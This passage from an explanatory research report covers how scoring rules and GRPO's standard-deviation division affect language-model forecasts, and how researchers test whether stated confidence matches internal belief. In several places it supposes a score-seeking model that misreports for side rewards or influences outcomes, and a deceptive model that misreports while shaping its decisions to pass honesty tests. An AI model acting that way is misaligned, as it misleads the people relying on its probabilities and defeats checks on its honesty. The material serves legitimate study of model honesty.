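The differences between the rules are less certain. The model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier loss (by 0.0005), and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best log score. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds each, the logarithmic score gave the lower average Brier loss, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the best four rules in the table. The logarithmic score's advantage in calibration held up better, with an average error of 0.043 compared with 0.066, although one logarithmic run reached 0.063.

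The rule with its weight concentrated near 0.5 did worst. It gives a probability of 0.5 about 1,300 times as much weight as a probability of 0.1, so it barely rewards a model for distinguishing an event with a 5% chance from one with a 10% chance. Most of the events in the data didn't happen, so such distinctions mattered. This looks like what Merkle and Steyvers call a practically non-strict rule, but Turtel and colleagues trained only one model with it. That model also wrote about seven times as much as the one trained on the spherical score, so the two models differed in how much computation they used as well as in how they were scored.

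Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into three parts: less bias in the general level of the forecasts, more information about which events would happen, and less random noise. Training with the logarithmic score cut the untrained model's estimated loss by 6.1% through less bias, 1.3% through more information and 2.6% through less noise. With the Brier score, the figures were 5.8%, 3.7% and 0.4%. In the repeated runs too, the Brier score added more information and the logarithmic score removed more noise.

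Under both rules, more than half of the estimated gain came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, and only 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. Some of the gain may be the easy reward that Lee and colleagues describe, and it might disappear on questions where most events happen.

### How a training algorithm can undo propriety

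These models learned through a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely. Standard GRPO also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps stabilise training. Turtel and colleagues left out this division, and a short calculation shows why.

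Suppose that the reports in a group lie close together around an average of r, and that one of them is r + d. In betting terms, this report gains about (1 − r)m(r)d over the average report if the event happens and loses about r · m(r)d if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected difference is

p(1 − r)m(r)d − (1 − p)r · m(r)d = (p − r)m(r)d.

Training favours the higher reports in the group when r is below p and the lower ones when r is above p. At r = p it favours neither, so subtracting the average preserves the incentive for honesty.

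Now divide by the standard deviation. If the reports have a standard deviation of s, the scores have one of about (1 − r)m(r)s if the event happens and r · m(r)s if it doesn't. After the division, the report r + d gets d/s in the first case and −d/s in the second, for an average of

p · d/s − (1 − p) · d/s = (2p − 1)d/s.

Neither r nor m(r) appears in this expression. Wherever the group's reports lie, training favours the highest if p is above one half and the lowest if p is below one half. The push is proportional to 2p − 1, the slope of the expected linear score. Once the reports are close together, the division makes any smooth, strictly proper rule act like the linear score, and the reports move towards 0 or 1.

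For example, suppose p is 0.7 and a group contains reports of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, all too high. The table shows each report's Brier score relative to the group's average, before and after the division.

| Report | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average | Divided, if it happens | Divided, if it doesn't | Divided, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | −0.008 | 0.032 | 0.004 | −1.24 | 1.22 | −0.51 |
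| 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.82 | 0.008 | −0.032 | −0.004 | 1.20 | −1.23 | 0.47 |

Before the division, the report of 0.82 loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. This asymmetry should pull the reports down to 0.7. The division makes the gain and the loss almost equal, so the report furthest from 0.7 comes out best.

In a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't change which answers do better than the group's average, because it multiplies every answer's difference from that average by the same positive number. The division causes trouble with forecasts because this number then depends on a chance outcome. The calculation assumes that every report in the group shares that outcome, but when a model states its confidence in its own answers, a group may contain both right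 and wrong answers. In a large mixed group, the standard deviation depends much less on luck, so the division should do less harm.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for this bias. The division multiplies a report's advantage by 1/σ₁ if the event happens and by 1/σ₀ if it doesn't, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spreads of the group's rewards in the two cases. When the reports are close together, the formula reduces to the push of 2p − 1. When they are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the bias disappears. The bias can therefore develop during training as the model's reports get closer together.

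The first test of the algorithm used artificial data, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had a random chance of "yes". The model was little more than a table of adjustable probabilities for giving each report from 1% to 99%. Under standard GRPO with the logarithmic score, it learned to report 1% for every category whose chance was below one half and 99% for every category above that, as the calculation predicts. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division or with either of two other common algorithms that don't use it.

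Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of biological experiments. The model stated the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. On genes left out of training, the calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Both versions gave probabilities on the right side of 50% about two thirds of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

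The score on validation data began to fall early in the standard GRPO run, but Bereket and Leskovec kept a late version to see the effect of continued training. A developer who watched that score could have stopped sooner and limited the decline. The versions trained without dividing by the standard deviation stayed calibrated after about 15 passes over the training questions, so repetition doesn't always cause the overfitting that Turtel and colleagues saw in 2025.

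Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. They show that, for large groups, the division trains the model as if each outcome's probability had first been divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, and the results rescaled to sum to 1. For a yes-or-no event and closely spaced reports, this makes the target odds

[p/(1 − p)] × [r/(1 − r)],

apart from the effect of a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation. If p is 0.7, a group of reports near 0.5 has a target of 0.7. Once the reports reach 0.7, the target is 0.84, and when they reach 0.84, it is 0.93. A group near 0.3 has a target of 0.5, so the target isn't always more extreme than p. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the distribution or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues stress that their result gives the direction of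 the next update and does not prove where training ends.

The division was tested on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a news archive before each forecast. The table shows the results at step 39 of training. The Brier loss here is the sum of the squared errors for all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Division | Brier loss | Log score | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 |
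|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training on a proper score with the division seems to have made its forecasts worse. Invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score, explain some of the gap between the two Brier models but almost none of the gap between the two logarithmic ones. Among valid forecasts, the division had no significant effect on how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. It mainly made the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies less closely, and in these runs it made the forecasts too extreme. The confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

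Turtel and colleagues had noticed the same drift in 2025, when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One answer described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and then gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the outer tenths. Some events are nearly certain, so these shares don't measure overconfidence directly, but a forecast of exactly 0 is too extreme when the chance is only "almost zero".

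Some answers from the version without the division mixed Chinese with English or broke down into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and trained on another 100,000 generated questions, after which 13.1% of forecasts were in the outer tenths. The resulting model's Brier loss was 0.192, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices at the same moments. Traders may have had information that the model lacked, but the gap suggests that the trained model was still well short of the best policy.

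### Clipped scores and unreadable answers

In 2026, Turtel and colleagues kept the logarithmic score finite by clipping reports to between 0.001 and 0.999. The clipped score is still proper, but it is not strictly proper at the ends of the scale. For example, a model with a credence of 0.0001 gets the same score from every report between 0 and 0.001.

In their experiments with the logarithmic score, Ye and colleagues raised the probability given to the outcome that occurred to 0.001 if it was lower, and left the other probabilities unchanged. A report of 0 then loses 6.9 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. They prove that this score isn't proper, using an example in which the credence is below 0.001. For a yes-or-no event, though, a report of 0 has a better expected score than an honest report whenever the credence is below about 0.0027. A model that gives an event one chance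 in 500 therefore does best by reporting 0. The gain in expected score is never more than about 0.001, so training may not teach the model to do this, but the incentive blurs distinctions between rare events, which are a reason one might choose the logarithmic score. The Brier score needs no such floor, and Ye and colleagues used it for their main model.

The fixed score for unreadable answers also matters. Under the Brier rule, an honest report's expected score is never below −0.25, so an unreadable answer scored at −0.25 never does better in expectation than an honest report.

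An unreadable answer scored at −0.25 can still beat a bad forecast, and models make many bad forecasts midway through training. A report's expected loss exceeds 0.25 whenever the report is further from the event's probability p than 0.5 is. If a model says 0.9 about events that happen 60% of the time, its expected score is −0.33, so an unreadable answer would score better on average. Training could then make unreadable answers more common before the model had learned to forecast. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used −0.25 only for evaluation. During training, they gave unreadable answers −1, the worst score a forecast can get.

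### Better evidence or better probabilities

A proper score rewards a forecaster for finding evidence as well as for reporting honestly, as McCarthy wanted for his weatherman. A forecaster with a credence of 0.5 expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she can first read an article that will move her credence to 0.2 or 0.8, that raises her expected score to −0.16.

Ye and colleagues trained an agent that chose its own searches, so its reward depended on both finding evidence and forecasting well from it. They prove that the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score by the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the loss from evidence the agent failed to find. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that differs from the event's probability given the evidence it did find. The reporting gap doesn't compare the forecast with a belief inside the model, so a small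 gap leaves open what the model believes.

The Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626 after full training without the division. To find out which skill had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that could not search.

- With the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's.
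- With the same reader, the trained model's articles lowered the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. This was also true of two readers from other developers, so the articles were more useful in general.
- With no articles at all, the trained model's loss was still 0.035 lower than the untrained model's.

Training therefore improved the reports more than the searches. More than half of the improvement in reporting appeared even when the model had no evidence, which suggests that the model had partly learned better default probabilities, as in the comparison of the five rules.

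### Selected by a score, or seeking one

A model can learn to write "70%" because that answer scores well, without wanting a high score or representing the score at all.

Two models could give identical forecasts throughout training, one because it has learned to turn evidence into a probability and the other because it works out which report will score best. If both have a credence of 0.7 and someone tells them that the linear score will apply to their next forecast, the first still reports 0.7 and the second reports 1. The second would also misreport for a large enough side reward or, where it could, try to influence the event to improve its score. The first would do these things only if training had happened to reward them.

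The sixth premise, that the agent chooses the report with the highest expected score, describes the second model. A payer might well prefer the first, because its reports don't depend on the incentives at the time. But then the scoring rule only helps explain how the model came to report as it does, and gives it no continuing reason to be honest. On questions unlike those in training, the first model may keep a habit that scored well in training, such as giving low probabilities.

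The forecasting experiments don't separate these two possibilities, and the prompts add a third, that a model may give calibrated probabilities partly because it is following instructions. Ye and colleagues told their agent that a proper scoring rule would score it and that both overconfidence and hedging would worsen its score. Turtel and colleagues asked in 2026 for a "well-calibrated forecast" and did not mention a score. Researchers could vary the rule that the prompt describes and keep the questions the same. If the reported probabilities didn't change, that would count against the idea that the model works out its best report from the stated incentives. If they moved towards 0 and 1 when the prompt described the linear score, the model would be taking the stated rule into account, though it might still be following what it took to be an instruction.

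## Testing whether a model's report matches its belief

To check whether a language model's report is honest, we need some idea of its credence apart from the number it writes. Scoring rules don't provide one, because the theory behind them assumes that the agent's credence is already given.

### What a model's credence could be

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "credence". For a mentalist, a credence is a real state of mind that, together with the agent's desires, causes its behaviour. For a behaviourist, it is a number worked out from the agent's choices. If someone chooses as though she were maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.7 for rain, then on this view her credence in rain is 0.7, regardless of her mental state.

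Keeling and Street defend three claims:

- When researchers write that a model is 75% confident, they generally mean it literally and in the mentalist sense. They are not using shorthand for the probability of the next token, because they attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film.
- It is plausible that language models have such credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
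- Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not find them, so published statements about what models believe could be mostly false.

Interpretationists in philosophy use a different standard for belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition requires no particular internal mechanism, so researchers can test whether a model meets it by observing the model's behavior.

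On any of these views, good calibration doesn't establish whether a model's reports match its credences, because calibration compares the reports only with the facts. Like the forecaster who reported the base rate every day, a model can be calibrated without reporting its credences. Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and others that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

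The three common ways of measuring a model's confidence all have problems. The simplest is to ask for a number. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may write "70%" once and "80%" the next time, and at most one of these can equal its credence. The number also depends on how the question is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and rephrased the request for a confidence level. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, though the sample is small.

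Another way to estimate a model's credence is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is. If a model answers "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "yes" 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the model's full distribution. But they see no explanation yet of why the frequency of an answer should then match the model's credence.

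Researchers can also read the probability that the model's next token is "yes". They can add the probabilities of other tokens that mean the same thing, such as "sure" and "absolutely". A token such as "probably" is harder to handle, because nobody has a rule for combining a 70% chance of writing "yes" with a 12% chance of writing "probably" into one degree of belief.

### Comparing reports with decisions

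Researchers can compare a model's reported probability with its decisions. Yamin and colleagues ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and then, in a separate conversation, ask what it would do about the same patient. They apply a sufficiency test and a monotonicity test to the results.

The sufficiency test checks whether the decisions contain information about the disease that the reports leave out. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, diagnoses the disease in 40 and rules it out in the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have the disease but only 10 of the 60 do, the disease is more common among the patients the model diagnosed, even though it gave everyone the same probability. Something other than the reported 30% must be guiding the decisions. The test doesn't require the 30% to be accurate. If half of each group had the disease,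 the model would pass despite being badly calibrated.

The monotonicity test checks whether, as the model's reported risk of illness rises, its choices as a whole shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. It can't check each action separately, because a model that can diagnose, rule out or defer may defer more often as the reported risk rises from low to medium and then less often as it becomes high.

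These tests apply to a large class of roughly rational agents, called perturbed utility maximisers. Let u(a, 1) be the value of action a if the patient has the disease and u(a, 0) its value if not. With credence p, the action's expected utility is

U(a, p) = p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0).

The agent chooses each action with a probability q(a), and picks these probabilities to maximise

Σ q(a)U(a, p) − C(q),

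where C is a strictly convex cost that allows for some randomness. For example, C could be a KL penalty for departing from a default way of acting, like the one developers use in training.

This expression depends on a patient's details only through p. Two patients with the same p therefore have the same choice probabilities, whatever u and C are, and any difference in the agent's choices for them is due to chance. So the sufficiency test can be run without knowing the model's utility.

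For the monotonicity test, take two credences p < p′ with best choice probabilities q and q′. The agent prefers q to q′ at p, and q′ to q at p′. Adding these two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

(p′ − p) Σ [q′(a) − q(a)] · d(a) ≥ 0, where d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0).

The average of d(a) over the agent's choices therefore never falls as the agent's credence rises. Yamin and colleagues don't know d for a language model, so they check whether any values of d would make this average rise with the model's reports. The model fails if none would.

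Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if some agent of roughly this kind, whose beliefs match the reports, would have produced the same data. Passing does not show that the model holds those beliefs because, as they point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and choose its actions to match.

The tests also can't establish that a report equals a credence. For a yes-or-no event, they depend only on which reports are equal and which are higher. A model that squared every credence before reporting it, giving 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.64 for 0.8, would get the same results as an honest one. This is because the utility can be anything, which also made it impossible to tell apart the two patients at risk of losing their sight.

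A model can also fail the sufficiency test while reporting its beliefs truthfully. The argument assumes that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model preferred whatever it did. Suppose that a model wrongly believes, and reports, that young and old patients all have a 30% risk, when the old ones are ill more often. If it diagnoses old patients more readily because it thinks a missed illness is worse for them, it breaks the assumption. Its decisions will then carry information about the disease that its reports do not, and it will fail the test.

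### Results from medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions.

Yamin and colleagues found with a statistical test that, in all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information about the disease that the reports did not. To measure how much, they predicted the disease first from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error, and in how many tasks each result was statistically clear.

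| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks with a clear reduction | Tasks with choices clearly in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The stronger models' decisions revealed fairly little that their reports left out. The gap was largest for heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 16.3% on average. Recalibrating the reports didn't make any model pass the sufficiency test. This is expected, because recalibration changes the reported probabilities but can't separate patients who received the same one.

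The monotonicity results were better. Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated the required order. In six others, the data were consistent both with choices that followed that order and with choices that did not change.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their reports would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's reports changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed more. Since squared error is a proper score, stable reports don't show whether a model takes the stated score into account.

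Another test measured coherence. The risk a model gives for a patient should equal the probability-weighted average of the risks it would give after learning a further fact, such as whether the patient exercises. All the models typically violated this by much more than a simple statistical predictor did. Those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so an agent's reports can guide its decisions even if its credences are incoherent.

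### One number behind sixteen answers

A single report is a noisy measurement of a model's belief, so Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from many answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked how likely the event was, including one that asked for an exact probability, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Wilder also worked on the medical study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

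Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. The stated probability equals z on average, with some random variation. For each decision, the model's probability π of acting satisfies

ln[π/(1 − π)] = α + β ln[z/(1 − z)],

where α and β are constants for that prompt and β is positive. The higher z is, the more likely the model is to act. After estimating the constants from some of the cases, they took new cases, inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the decisions. They also did the reverse.

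One measure of success was concordance, the chance that the prediction correctly orders two cases in which a model gave different answers. Guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and considerably lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves barely improved the predictions. For the most capable models, the fitted relationship also carried over to domains and kinds of decision that it hadn't been fitted to.

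Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all the other available answers and measured its predictive performance by how far its concordance exceeded 0.5. In the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of that performance. For example, if the inferred z had a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would have at least 0.86. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

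Twelve of the decisions also test the numerical scale, which the tests by Yamin and colleagues can't do. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was at least 33.3%. Others offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't, or said that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. A risk-neutral agent should treat all three alike. If a model has a credence of 0.5 but reports 0.25, it will act when given the 33.3% threshold, even though the probability it reported is below that threshold.

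Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which each model acted half the time. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its results differed little between the three versions of the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. The estimates rely on a model following the instructions, and a deceptive model could apply the threshold to the false probability it reports.

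A hidden number that predicts behaviour this well is not necessarily a belief. A spreadsheet that estimated each patient's risk from age and medical history and compared it with the stated threshold would do even better. An interpretationist can say that the spreadsheet has a very thin kind of belief, or can require successful predictions over a wider range of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, so a model could estimate the probability afresh each time and apply the rule it had been given. The only lasting belief behind its 16 answers would then be a disposition to make similar estimates.

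### Whose credence is it?

If a model forms its estimate while it reasons, two conversations about the same case can end in different credences. Smolin and Wilder had two models each write five separate lines of reasoning about a case, then sampled five probabilities after each one. Across 30 cases per domain, the line of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in a case's probabilities. Reports generally predicted a decision better when they followed the same reasoning as the decision than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

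Honesty concerns the credence an agent has when it makes the report, so the relevant credence here is the model's credence given what it has written so far. This complicates the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues asked for the report and the decision in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. But a model could reason its way to 0.3 in one conversation and 0.5 in the other, and be honest in both. Its decision would then reflect an estimate that isn't in the report, and may carry extra information about the disease. This could explain some of the failures in the medical tasks.

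### Does confidence cause the behaviour?

A model's reports and decisions could be correlated even if the model didn't use its confidence to decide, because both could reflect features of the case. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this possibility from actual use of confidence by intervening inside a model.

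In one study, researchers gave models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured a model's confidence by taking the probability it gave to its chosen answer and recalibrating it using other questions. They also asked the model to rate how likely that answer was to be right. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its measured confidence from the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

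For the intervention, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its output) can be inspected. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model was confident and over 25 on which it was less confident, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the largest subtraction and 7.0% of the time with the largest addition.

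That is strong evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but weaker evidence that this something is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their two groups also differed in how inclined the model was to abstain. Adding the difference between the groups may therefore have worked partly by directly raising or lowering the probability of abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, but that measure includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the behaviour it is meant to explain.

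Their results on stated confidence don't have this problem. In all four models they analysed, the stated rating and the probability of the chosen answer each helped to predict abstention after they had accounted for the other. This was true even though the rating distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability did. The result is evidence against the idea that a model's stated confidence has no connection to its behaviour.

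It also suggests that these models had more than one kind of confidence, since the two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Smolin and Wilder found that one number was enough. The results may differ because most of the models in the abstention study answered with a single digit, without reasoning, whereas reasoning before every answer could bring a model's various signals together. The studies also used different models, and GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.6 Terra.

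When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained too often. Even with a measured confidence of 80% and a threshold of only 46%, it abstained about half the time. If it had acted on that confidence as instructed, it would have answered nearly every time.

### Probes inside a forecasting model

Researchers can also try to read a model's confidence directly from its activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that answers questions about future events and states a probability that its answer is right. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would turn out to be correct. Some of the researchers work at Eternis,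 which makes the forecaster.

The table compares the probes with stated confidence for this model and two general-purpose models. The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | Ranking score, probe | Ranking score, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
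| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The Eternis model was overconfident when it stated high probabilities. It was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and only 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. The probe had less than half the calibration error of the stated probabilities, which might suggest that the model internally represented a better probability than the one it gave.

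But the probe had been trained on the outcomes of other forecasts, and nobody had corrected the stated confidence in the same way. The probe and the stated confidence ranked the Eternis model's answers equally well, so a correction that lowered 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% could probably remove most of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence in a separate experiment on competition mathematics, using a model trained by the method of Ma and colleagues. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better.

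A better ranking, as in the GLM models, is harder to dismiss because it shows that the activations contain information about correctness that the stated confidence lacks. When Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the model's reasoning revealed the answer or probability early, the advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

Even so, a model can contain information about whether its answer is correct without having a belief about it. The Eternis model was right at least 86% of the time when the news articles in its prompt contained the answer, and at most 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles contained the answer, even if the model never used that fact to judge how likely it was to be right. Yamin and colleagues object more generally that training a probe on labels brings in outside information, so its output is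 hard to interpret as the model's own belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could even predict the truth from a model's desires, if the model happened to desire things that were true.

A gap between a model's reported probability and a probe's estimate doesn't show that the model is hiding what it believes, and neither does a gap between the report and its recalibrated version.

Sarfati and colleagues offer some evidence that their probe tracks what drives the forecasts. They removed articles from the prompt one at a time, or inserted a misleading one, and compared the resulting changes in the probe and in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points without any detectable change in the written reasoning, and the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast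 in 79% of them. The probe can therefore detect an influence that is missing from the written reasoning, which is why they call it a lie detector. But the probe and the stated probability mostly agreed in these cases, so they provide no examples of a report that departs from a belief.

The abstention study tests more directly whether a model uses the information a probe can read from its activations. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered and looked for information about correctness that its two confidence measures didn't contain. Any such information predicted abstention no better than chance.
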